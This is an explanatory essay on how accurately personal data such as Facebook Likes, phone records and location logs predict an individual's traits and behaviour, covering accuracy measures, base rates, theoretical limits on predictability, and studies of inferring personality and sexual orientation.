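# How well large-scale data can predict an individual's behaviour, and who should be allowed to use such tools

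## Digital traces and how a prediction about one person is made

Companies, governments and researchers use large collections of personal data to predict how individuals vote, what they earn, and whether they will repay a loan or commit a crime. Who should be allowed to use such data depends partly on how much they reveal about a person, but the relationship is not simple. An inaccurate tool has little benefit to justify the loss of privacy, but an accurate one can do more damage if it is misused.

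Predictions about a person draw on digital traces, the records that people leave as a by-product of using phones, websites, payment systems and public services. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for finding errors in research with online data, uses the term for both the content that users make (posts, photos, profile texts) and the records of what they do, such as liking, viewing or downloading. Records of activity exist even for people who never post anything. Kohl's *The Pixelated Person* adds traces from outside the web, including physical movements, driving behaviour, heart rate, sleeping patterns and typing rhythm.

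Firms and agencies mostly collect digital traces to run a service rather than to measure people, so a trace usually lacks what *From traces to measures* (2024) calls an inherent target of measurement. *Big data challenges for the social sciences* (2016) goes further and argues that a trace is evidence only of itself until someone has validated its link to another attribute. For example, a "like" on a band's page shows that somebody clicked on it, but a researcher has to demonstrate that such clicks correlate with age or political views.

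### Who holds the data

Private firms hold much of the digital trace data. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) lists social media platforms, smartphone systems, search engines, photo storage, e-mail services, banks, energy providers and online shops. Phone operators hold data too, logging who called whom, when, and through which mast. Outside researchers can see far less. Technology companies have closed many of the interfaces academics once used to download data, and those interfaces gave access only to public material, never to location histories or private messages.

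Each of these firms sees part of a person's life. Data brokers combine these parts by collecting personal data from many sources, then sell the data or access to it. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) gives the example of an invented retailer that takes the names and addresses of its thousand best customers to a broker. The broker adds magazine subscriptions and warranty cards, along with clues to income, children and home value, and the retailer then looks for similar households near its new branch. Brokers' files can also include much more sensitive data, such as precise location, biometrics, citizenship, union membership and reproductive health, according to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy. The campaign group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse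 merged the registries of five US states for *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) and counted more than 750 brokers.

Governments keep records on tax, schooling, health, benefits and convictions, and can also buy data from brokers. They began mining such data early. *Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier, 2006) cites an official 2004 count of 122 US federal data-mining programmes that used personal information, excluding classified ones.

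Staying off a platform offers limited protection against prediction. Friends tend to resemble each other, so an analyst can estimate things about a person from data on the people around them. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, calls this shadow profiling and notes that researchers have shown how it could expose the sexuality of people who do not use social networks.

### From a table of people to a score for one

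*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) shows each step of a prediction. The researchers began with a table of 58,466 rows, one for each American volunteer who had used a particular Facebook app, and 55,814 columns, one for each thing a user could have "liked". A cell held a 1 if that person had liked that thing and a 0 if not.

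Next the researchers needed to know the answers for some of the people. They had the gender of 57,505 users from Facebook profiles, but information on drug use for only 856, who had filled in a survey. Some answers were estimates. They assigned ethnic origin by looking at profile pictures, and sexual orientation from the profile field "Interested in". A model fitted to such labels can only reproduce them, including their mistakes.

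They then compressed the 55,814 columns into 100 summary columns, called components, with a technique (singular-value decomposition) that exploits the fact that certain Likes tend to occur together. To predict a number such as age, they fitted a formula of this form:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each C is a person's value on one component, and each β is a weight. To fit the formula, a computer searches for the weights that bring its predictions closest to the known answers. For yes-or-no traits, logistic regression turns the same kind of sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

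A model with many weights can match the known answers by absorbing the quirks of the people in the table. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, which checks the model on people whose data they did not use to build it. Kosinski and colleagues split their volunteers into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter test, a contest in which 160 teams predicted outcomes for American families. They kept some of the true outcomes hidden from everyone until the contest closed, so that no team could tune its model to them.

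To score a new person, the computer works out her 100 components from her Likes and applies weights derived entirely from other people's data. If her score for a trait is 0.7 and the model is well calibrated, about seven in ten people with traces like hers have the trait, but the score doesn't show whether she is one of them. Kohl makes the same point with the generalisation that young men drive recklessly, which may be true of the group but permits no firm conclusion about any particular young man.

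The individual clues are often weak and sometimes odd. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence in the Facebook sample. Fewer than 5% of users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on popular pages, each of which shifted the estimate a little. A person who avoids the obvious clues can still receive an accurate score. The held-out test, however, checks a model only on people drawn from the same pool. These volunteers were 25.6 years old on average and 62% were women, so the test gives little assurance that the model would be accurate for someone unlike them, such as a retired farmer.

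### Four tasks that people confuse

Newspapers, vendors and some researchers use "predict" for several different things. One is trait inference, which means estimating something that is already true of a person from other data about them. Kosinski and colleagues did this. So did Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), who estimated the incomes of 2,623 Americans in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. The person usually knows the true answer at the time of the estimate.

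Re-identification means finding out which named person an anonymous or pseudonymous record belongs to. Suppose a phone company releases location logs without names, and somebody knows that a colleague was at a certain clinic on Monday morning and a certain station on Tuesday night. If only one log fits both facts, it is the colleague's. The method only needs a record distinctive enough to have a single match, so it works without a fitted model or a theory of behaviour.

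Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, describe forecasting as using information from the past to predict what will happen to someone in the future. An illness or a chance meeting may intervene after the data end, and even the best possible model leaves some error, called irreducible error. Good results in trait inference are therefore weak evidence for good forecasts. Salganik and colleagues point out that even their contest was easier than pure forecasting, because the teams could see the age-15 outcomes for half of the families before predicting the rest.

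An accurate forecast of what a person will do can mislead someone trying to change that behaviour. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two randomised trials with over 53,000 students at New York community colleges. Some students received e-mails and texts urging them to renew their financial aid applications by a deadline, while a control group received only the usual college e-mails. The messages raised on-time applications from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

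The economists then asked whom a college should contact if it could reach only some students. Choosing those whom a model rated least likely to apply did very badly, although it seems intuitive, because the messages worked better on students with middling or high chances, who needed only a small push. By giving priority to students in the middle, a college could contact half of the students and still get about 75% of the benefit of contacting everyone.

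The effect of a message on one student is the difference between what she does if she receives it and what she would do if she did not, and nobody can observe both. Researchers can estimate such effects by comparing similar students who were randomly assigned to different groups. Past records alone do not provide that comparison, however many there are.

### How researchers measure accuracy

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the trait above a random person who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two smokers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-smokers score 0.6 and 0.2. The model ranks three of the four possible pairs of a smoker and a non-smoker correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay from heterosexual men. This means the model ranks the gay man higher in 88% of pairs with one man from each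 group, not that 88% of the men it labels gay are gay. That second percentage also depends on how common the trait is, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample were recorded as gay.

For numbers such as income or school grades, researchers often report R², the share of the differences between people that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

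If three pupils have grades of 2, 3 and 4, guessing the average, 3, for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5 has squared errors that add up to 0.5, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. An R² of 0 means the model is no better than guessing the average, and R² can fall below 0 when the model is tested on people whose data were not used to build it. Some studies report a correlation, r, instead, which is roughly comparable to R² once squared. The best correlation Matz and colleagues obtained for income from Facebook data alone was 0.43, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.18.

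Precision and recall measure how well a model does once someone uses its scores to flag people. Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of the people being sought who were flagged. If a tax office is looking for 50 evaders and flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Medical researchers call these measures positive predictive value and sensitivity. Studies report them less often than the AUC. Of the 104 studies of suicidal thoughts and behaviour reviewed in *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, 84 gave an AUC and only 46 gave precision.

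All these figures need to be compared with those of a baseline, a simple prediction rule. Because 62% of the Facebook volunteers were women, a rule that always answers "woman" is right 62% of the time. Salganik and colleagues chose a more demanding baseline that used four facts about each family: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Matz and colleagues compared their model with socio-demographic variables and found that Facebook data raised R² by 6 to 16 percentage points, which is the part of the total that the traces contributed.

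### Rare acts and false alarms

The reliability of a flag depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the predicted trait or event is in the population. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million will commit some act, and a test is right 99% of the time, both for those who will commit it and for those who will not. The test flags 99 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 will commit the act, a precision of about 1%.

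Recall in this example is 99% and the AUC is 0.99, so a seller could truthfully advertise both. Meanwhile a rule that declares everybody innocent is right 99.99% of the time, and finds no one. The same test becomes far more trustworthy as the act becomes more common:

| People in a million who will commit the act | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
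| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

Real tests are much weaker than this imaginary one. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.93, which look respectable. The paper also gives likelihood ratios, calculated as recall divided by the share of unaffected people whom a test wrongly flags. The pooled algorithms had ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 99 for the imaginary test. Suicide in the general population has a yearly base rate of 0.01% (again 100 in a million), so these ratios give a precision of at most 0.1%, or one correct flag in a thousand. Precision rises to between 53% and 66% among people recently treated in hospital for self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year.

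In 2006, critics of American counterterrorism programmes based their main argument on the base rate, or how rare terrorist plots are. Schneier, a security specialist, calculated that a very accurate system searching a trillion everyday events for ten plots would give the police 27 million leads a day. Jonas and Harper added that terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another for a model to learn a pattern from them.

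Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered them before a US Senate committee. He accepted the arithmetic for a single test but argued that real systems screen in stages, and that models can look for more common preparatory acts such as identity theft. The example partly supports his argument for screening in stages. If the 10,098 people in it take a second test of the same quality, about 98 of the guilty and 100 of the innocent remain, and precision rises from 1% to almost 50%. But this holds only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both tests flag the same innocent habits, the second removes few people. The second test also requires collecting more data on some 10,000 innocent people, and Taipale said that only more research on working systems could show whether such burdens were acceptable.

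Advertising tolerates errors that would ruin a criminal investigation. Jonas and Harper estimate that more than 90% of the people targeted by direct marketing are the wrong ones, and that each mistake costs the sender perhaps a dollar and takes a moment of the recipient's time. If a letter costs a dollar and 5% of recipients respond, a shop pays $20 for each customer it wins, which may be worthwhile. The shop cares about lift, the response rate among the people it selects compared with the rate in the whole population. Taipale notes that if everyone would respond at 2.5% and the selected group responds at 5%, the shop has halved its costs. By that standard the imaginary test is excellent, because the people it flags are 98 times as likely to be guilty as people in the whole population. Its worth depends on whether a flag leads to a letter, a second look at a file or an arrest.

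Even a prediction made for marketing can do harm. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. They warn that in a family where pregnancy would put an unmarried woman in danger, a flood of vouchers for maternity clothes could end in tragedy, whether or not she was pregnant.

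## Theory: what limits the prediction of one person

A model can predict a person badly because it is a poor model, or because its data lack the necessary information. Anyone deciding whether to build a better model or collect more data needs to know which. Researchers have studied this by splitting the errors of existing models into parts, and by estimating the best accuracy any model could reach on a given record of behaviour.

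### Irreducible error and learning error

If a model has identical data on several people, it has to make the same prediction for all of them. When researchers score predictions by squared error, the best choice is the group's average outcome. The prediction can still miss because a person differs from that average, or because the model has the average wrong. Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to separate the two:

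E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is the data about a person, f(X) is the model's prediction and E stands for an average. The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with identical data. The second is learning error, the squared gap between the prediction and those people's true average outcome.

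Suppose two pupils have identical records and go on to earn grades of 2 and 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which misses each by 1, so the irreducible squared error is 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better algorithm could remove. Only more information that distinguishes the two pupils could bring the error below 1.

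| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Data on more people | Unchanged | Falls |
| A better algorithm | Unchanged | Can fall |
| More facts about each person | Falls | May rise |

More facts about each person can raise learning error because each one multiplies the combinations that a model has to learn about. In the prediction contest for American families, the teams had 12,942 survey responses per family but only 2,121 children whose grades they could learn from. A model that used just 1,000 of those responses, with one weight for each response and one for each pair, would have 500,500 weights to estimate.

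To find out where irreducible error comes from, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of these families. The contest had asked teams to predict children's grades at age 15 from data that ended at age 9. The researchers deliberately chose many children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

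The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 for a boy the researchers call Charles, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school and mostly did well when he worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually realised and ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered. A survey that stopped when he was nine could not have recorded the move to the basement, however good its questions.

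Other misses had causes that a survey could have captured. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. The survey had not measured this network, and Lola earned 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. She earned 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71. The interviews did not reveal a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

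The families already knew how things had turned out, and people can usually find a reason for a bad school year. Other children may well have moved to a basement and kept their grades. The cases show how such errors can arise, but not how much of the total error each source accounts for.

### Irreducible given which data?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to how researchers use the word "irreducible", because an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of data may be easy to predict from another. A survey that ended at age nine could not capture Charles's move, but his school's login records might have shown a change within weeks.

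Their own scheme divides error more finely. Some comes from a model that only approximates the true relationship, some from poor measurement of the outcome, and some from poor or missing information about the person. Research can, in principle, remove all of these. The rest is aleatoric error, or pure chance. Nobody can measure it, because it looks the same as the effect of a fact nobody has thought to collect. Researchers therefore cannot infer a fixed limit on prediction from the failures of today's models. Yan and Rahal even allow that life courses may one day be trivial to predict.

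Lundberg and colleagues could accept much of this, since they define irreducible error relative to a task, meaning a particular outcome, dataset and gap in time. They disagree with Yan and Rahal mainly about what to expect. They expect low accuracy to be the norm when researchers forecast life outcomes from long-running surveys, because a long gap leaves room for events like the one in the basement. Yan and Rahal worry that such pessimism will discourage policies that use better predictions to prevent harm.

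Their argument shows that no one has proved a ceiling on accuracy, which is weaker than evidence that accuracy will rise. They also agree that the gap in time between the data and the outcome matters, and give the example that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than her vote three elections from now. But shortening the gap leaves less time to prevent trouble, because login records from the bad term would describe trouble that had already begun.

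### An upper bound from phone records

Researchers can estimate a limit on accuracy without building a predictive model when a record of behaviour is long and repetitive. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) did this in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, using three months of mobile phone billing records. From about 10 million people, they chose 50,000 who used their phones at least once every two hours on average. Each call showed which mast the person was near, and a mast covered about 3 square kilometres. They dropped the 5,000 with the most gaps in their records and analysed the other 45,000.

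They began with each person's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 if the next location is certain, 1 if it is a coin toss between two places, and 6 if it is a random choice among 64. They estimated it from how often a person's sequence of hourly locations repeats itself:

S ≈ n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

Here n is the number of hours, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of locations that starts at hour i and has not occurred before. People with fixed routines repeat long runs, which makes the Λs large and the entropy low. The most common value was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to a random choice between fewer than two places each hour.

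Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s, turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person with entropy S moves among N places, no method that relies on her past movements can predict her location with an average accuracy above Π, where Π solves this equation:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term covers the times when it is wrong, and treats the other N − 1 places as equally likely.

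If S = 0.8 and N = 50, then log₂ 49 is about 5.61, and we can solve the equation approximately by trying values of Π. At Π = 0.90, the right side is 0.469 + 0.561 = 1.03, which is too high. At 0.95, it is 0.286 + 0.281 = 0.57, which is too low. At 0.926, it is 0.381 + 0.415, or almost exactly 0.8, so the upper bound is about 92.6%. Song and colleagues found that the bounds for their 45,000 users clustered tightly around 93%, even for people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

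This number is a theoretical limit, not an accuracy that somebody has achieved. The equation spreads the leftover probability evenly over 49 places, the assumption that gives the highest possible limit. If someone had a 76% chance of being in one place and a 24% chance of being in one other in any given hour, with the pair of places changing through the day, her entropy would also be about 0.8 bits, yet nobody could predict her location more than 76% of the time. The most accurate rule that Song and colleagues tried guessed the place where a person is usually found at that hour of the week, and it was right about 70% of the time.

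The entropy figure is an estimate. For a typical user, the phone company had no location for about 70% of the hours, so the researchers extrapolated to a complete record and checked the method on 100 people with hourly data. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) adds that Fano's inequality is meant for sources whose probabilities are known in advance, and those for human movement are unknown.

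### Why later figures are lower

Most people are in the same place at three o'clock as they were at two. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) measured how much this matters for prediction, using phone location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them students. With hourly steps and areas about as large as those in the 2010 study, they found an upper bound of 95.5% on predictability. Always guessing that a person would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time.

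They then excluded the periods when people stayed put and considered only which place a person would go to next. The upper bound on accuracy fell to 71.1%. A simple Markov model, which predicts the place a person has most often gone to from her current location, was right 39.8% of the time.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, used data from the same Copenhagen project and found much the same pattern:

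| Question | Upper bound | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which mast in the next hour? (Song and colleagues) | 93% | 70% (usual place at that hour) |
| Which area in the next hour? (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 95.5% | 88.3% (stays put) |
| Which place next? (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 71.1% | 39.8% (most common next move) |
| Which place next? (Cuttone and colleagues) | 68% | about 40% (most common next move) |

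Cuttone and colleagues also found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person had not yet visited during the study. A model that can only choose among known places gets all of those moves wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75–80%.

The bound also depends on the number of places in the equation. Someone who is at home cannot be in another city five minutes later, so not every known place is a possible next location. With an entropy of 0.8 bits, cutting the options from 50 to 10 lowers the bound from 92.6% to about 90%. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), describes a study that made this correction and found that it lowered the bound by more than 30% in some settings.

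The figures rise again when the predictions are less specific. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues followed 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire and calculated an upper limit of 88% on how predictable their movements were. Their Markov models reached 87% for one type of user and 95% for another. But as Cuttone and colleagues explain, those models predicted only the county-sized area where a person would end the day. That may be precise enough for an epidemiologist, but not for someone trying to find a particular person.

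### Outcomes that depend on other people

People largely control their own movements, but popularity, sales and careers also depend on how others react. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes success as a mixture of luck and skill, where skill means any stable quality of a person or product. If F is the share of the variance in success that remains among people or products of equal skill, then a perfect model has an R² of 1 − F. If success were pure luck, F would be 1 and even a perfect model would do no better than guessing the average.

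Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often other users would share a tweet, using 852 million tweets with links that 51 million users posted in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Models that used only information about the content had an R² below 0.05. The best model reached 0.48 on a subset of tweets with full data, and a model that used only the poster's past success did almost as well as one that used all the other information combined. The researchers took this as a sign that much of the remaining error was luck, though they acknowledged that they could not rule out a better model.

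To isolate the effect of luck, they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million accounts. The researchers knew exactly who had started each post and how infectious it was, so any remaining error was due to chance. When all posts were equally infectious, R² was as high as 0.93 in the settings that best matched Twitter. When infectiousness varied by just 15%, R² fell to 0.60, probably because a few very infectious posts grew large and the sizes of large cascades vary enormously. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R², which fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 in another set of runs as the error in estimating infectiousness grew from 20% to 30%.

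The simulated network was much simpler than a real one, and a different design would change the exact figures. The study is also about what happens to posts, so it has little bearing on predicting whether someone will be at home tonight. It is more relevant to predicting who will succeed, because success can depend on chance reactions by others that build on each other.

### Predicting people from their friends

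The same mathematics can measure how much a person's friends reveal about her. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, collected 30.9 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated how well anyone could predict a user's next word from her own earlier posts, and then from her friends' earlier posts. For the second estimate, they looked for runs of words in her posts that had already appeared in a friend's posts.

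A user's own past posts gave an average upper bound on predictive accuracy of about 53%, compared with 0.02% for a random pick from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Posts by eight or nine friends gave a bound just as high. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of friends, the researchers estimated bounds of about 61% from friends alone and 64% from friends and the user together. They concluded that if someone deletes her account, the platform may keep about 95% of its potential accuracy in predicting her.

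Much of that 61% has nothing to do with friendship. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the friends with random users, or with random posts from the same hour, the bound still levelled off at 51%, about ten percentage points lower than with real friends. Strangers' posts help prediction because English phrases recur and Twitter users discuss the same news.

The figures are also limits on predicting words, and the researchers made no actual predictions. They suggest that a model of a user's language could estimate how likely she is to make a given political statement, but they did not build one. They add that someone who leaves a platform changes what her friends post there, so the friends' data may gradually become a worse guide to her. The study therefore supports the idea behind shadow profiling but does not show how accurate such a profile would be.

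Strangers' records can also help predict a person's movements. Chen, Kelty and Foucault Welles (2021), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, compared people's friends with strangers who happened to be in the same places at the same times. Three to seven of these strangers provided as much information about a person's movements as the closest friend. Friends' records together could provide up to 94% of the predictability in a person's own record, and strangers' records up to 85%. These are shares of a modest total, since Xu and colleagues report that in one of the datasets a person's own record gave a bound on predictability of only 47%.

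### Judging a tool against a bound

Suppose a company tells a police force that its program predicts a suspect's location with 90% accuracy. If the company means where the suspect will be in the next hour, to within a kilometre or two, the Copenhagen data suggest that guessing the suspect will stay put would be almost as accurate. If it means the next place the suspect will visit, 90% is well above the upper bounds of about 70%, and the force should suspect an error or that the company measured something else without saying so.

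A claim of accuracy above a bound can be true, because each bound applies to one kind of data. The 71% bound assumes that the program has only a person's past locations, so a program that could also read the person's calendar might exceed it. Xu and colleagues describe research in New York and Tokyo where adding the time of day and the type of place raised the bound. But in another study they review, combining check-ins from Instagram and Foursquare did not make people's movements noticeably more predictable.

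Xu and colleagues recommend comparing a bound with the accuracy of existing models to decide whether further work is worthwhile. The comparison is informative when the two are close, as in Côte d'Ivoire. In Copenhagen they are far apart, with a bound of 71% and an accuracy of 40%. In such cases the models may be poor or the bound may be too high, and it is impossible to tell which from the comparison alone.

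Average accuracy also hides variation over the day. In the 2010 phone data, guessing that a person was in their usual place was right about 90% of the time at night and least often around lunch and the journey home. A detective is more likely to care about the one evening when a suspect breaks her routine than about a typical night.

The entropy method also needs a long sequence of similar events, such as thousands of hourly locations or words. Most people rarely or never default on a loan, drop out of school or commit a serious crime, so there is no sequence from which to calculate a bound. Buyers of tools that forecast these events have to rely on tests of the tools on held-out data.

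## Tests of inferring private traits from likes, phones and writing

Inferences about traits are easier to test than forecasts, because the true answer already exists and researchers can often get it by asking. They have tested inferences from Facebook Likes, phone logs and, more recently, online writing. Sex and ethnicity are much easier to infer than personality or income.

### Facebook Likes

The 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues set the terms of the debate. From the Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, its model reached these AUCs for traits with two possible values:

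| Groups the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Gay and heterosexual women | 0.75 |
| Single people and couples; users and non-users of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65–0.73 |
| People whose parents separated before they were 21, and others | 0.60 |

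According to the paper's abstract, the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of men, one from each group, that the model has to rank, so 88% is not the share of individual men it classifies correctly.

We can roughly estimate how many flags would be right by combining the AUC with how common the trait is, and assuming that the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.88 then puts the centres of the curves 1.66 standard deviations apart. Suppose 43 of 1,000 men are gay, as in the sample, and the cut-off is set so that the model flags half of them. It would flag about 22 gay men and 46 heterosexual men, so about two of every three flags would be wrong. The same calculation for ethnicity gives about nine in ten correct flags when the model flags half of the African American users, because the AUC is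 higher and the trait is more common.

Although the flag is weak, a flagged man in this example is about seven times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random.

For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations between predicted and actual values. The highest was 0.75, for age, and the correlation for intelligence was 0.39. They measured personality with the Big Five, the standard model in psychology, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The correlation was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 for the other three traits and satisfaction with life.

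Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a person's Likes are about as informative about openness as a personality questionnaire, whose openness scores correlate at only 0.50 when people take it twice. But the questionnaire had just 20 items for all five traits, so the Likes matched a rather crude test. For the other traits, the predictions reached only about half of the questionnaire's reliability.

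With a single random Like, the model predicted better than guessing, and each further Like improved its accuracy by less than the one before. The median user had 68 Likes.

### Computers and friends as judges

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared computer predictions from Facebook Likes with judgments by people who knew the person. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Their answers correlated at 0.56 with the computer's predictions and at 0.49 with their Facebook friends' judgments. Stanford University (2015) reported that only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy.

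*Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the differences between people, because that share is the correlation squared. The computer's correlation of 0.56 accounts for 31% and the friends' 0.49 for 24%, so both leave most of the differences unexplained.

A correlation also implies how often a prediction puts someone on the correct side of the average. If predicted and actual scores follow a joint bell curve, the chance is:

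½ + arcsin(r) / π

The computer would judge 69% of people correctly (r = 0.56), compared with 66% for friends (r = 0.49) and 50% for a coin toss.

The study measured accuracy against the volunteers' descriptions of themselves. A friend may notice things that a person would not admit on a questionnaire, and this comparison counts such insight as error. Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this by also checking how well the judgments predicted other facts, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments predicted these better than the friends' did, and sometimes better than the volunteers' own scores. One possible reason is that Likes also reflect age, sex and social class, so a "personality" score calculated from them may contain information about much besides personality.

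### Phone logs

Unlike likes, which are public statements of taste, phone logs record behaviour that people hardly notice. *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) analysed 30 days of logs from 624 volunteers in Germany, collected by a research app on their Android phones. The app recorded calls, app use, music, locations and battery charging, but not the content of messages or calls. The volunteers also answered a 300-item questionnaire that measured the five main personality traits and 30 narrower ones.

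The researchers turned 25 million logged events into 1,821 variables and tested their models on people whose data they had held out. For 57% of the 35 traits, the models beat a rule that always guesses the average. They did best on sociableness, one of the narrower traits, with a median correlation of 0.40, and could not predict agreeableness. People who made more calls, especially at night, tended to score higher on sociableness. Tidy people were apparently more likely to unplug their phones when the charge was over 60%.

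| Data and trait | r | Share of differences explained | Right side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes: openness (Kosinski and colleagues) | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Likes: satisfaction with life (Kosinski and colleagues) | 0.17 | 3% | 55% |
| Likes: personality (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Phone logs: extraversion (Stachl and colleagues) | 0.37 | 14% | 62% |
| Phone logs: conscientiousness (Stachl and colleagues) | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
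| Phone logs: agreeableness (Stachl and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0% | 52% |

Stachl and colleagues consider their figures conservative. They think larger samples, longer logs and the content of messages would almost certainly raise accuracy. However, their significant results averaged close to 0.34, the mean an earlier review found for social media studies, although the two kinds of data have little in common.

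### A few relevant records against many phone records

A company or public agency with access to phone data may already hold more useful data. In *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of data for 521 students at the Technical University of Denmark. Over two years, phones recorded the students' class attendance, time on campus, phone use in class and social contacts. Surveys measured their personality, and official registers provided their earlier school grades and their parents' income, wealth and education.

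The researchers tried to predict whether each student's university grades fell in the bottom 20%, middle 60% or top 20%. Always answering "middle" would be right for 60% of the students, so they used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each of the three groups. Guessing scores 33%. Predictions from the phone and survey data scored 43%, and those from the register data scored 58%. Combining the two gave no significant gain over the registers alone.

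A model that used only past grades beat a model that used everything else, including the phone data, by 18 percentage points. The phone data had an advantage in timing, since researchers collected them while the students were at university, whereas the register data ended before enrolment. Sune Lehmann, one of the researchers, compared the task with predicting someone's time over 100 metres, where an earlier time may be a better guide than blood samples and muscle biopsies. In the University of Copenhagen's *Big Brother isn’t always as clever as we think*, he said that large behavioural datasets offer "mediocre answers to a broad range of questions".

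The finding depends on having a good record of the same behaviour. Universities have their students' past grades, but advertisers do not, and no register lists people's sexual orientation. The researchers also note that the students all came from one technical university and were similar in age and background. Still, the study undermines a common defence of collecting intrusive data, which is that the data predict behaviour better than chance. Beating chance is not enough to justify collecting phone records if school records predict grades better still.

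### Language models as readers of posts

The models described so far had to learn from hundreds or thousands of people whose traits were already known. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can skip this step because they have learned from vast amounts of text how different people write and live. A user can paste in someone's posts and ask for that person's age or home town.

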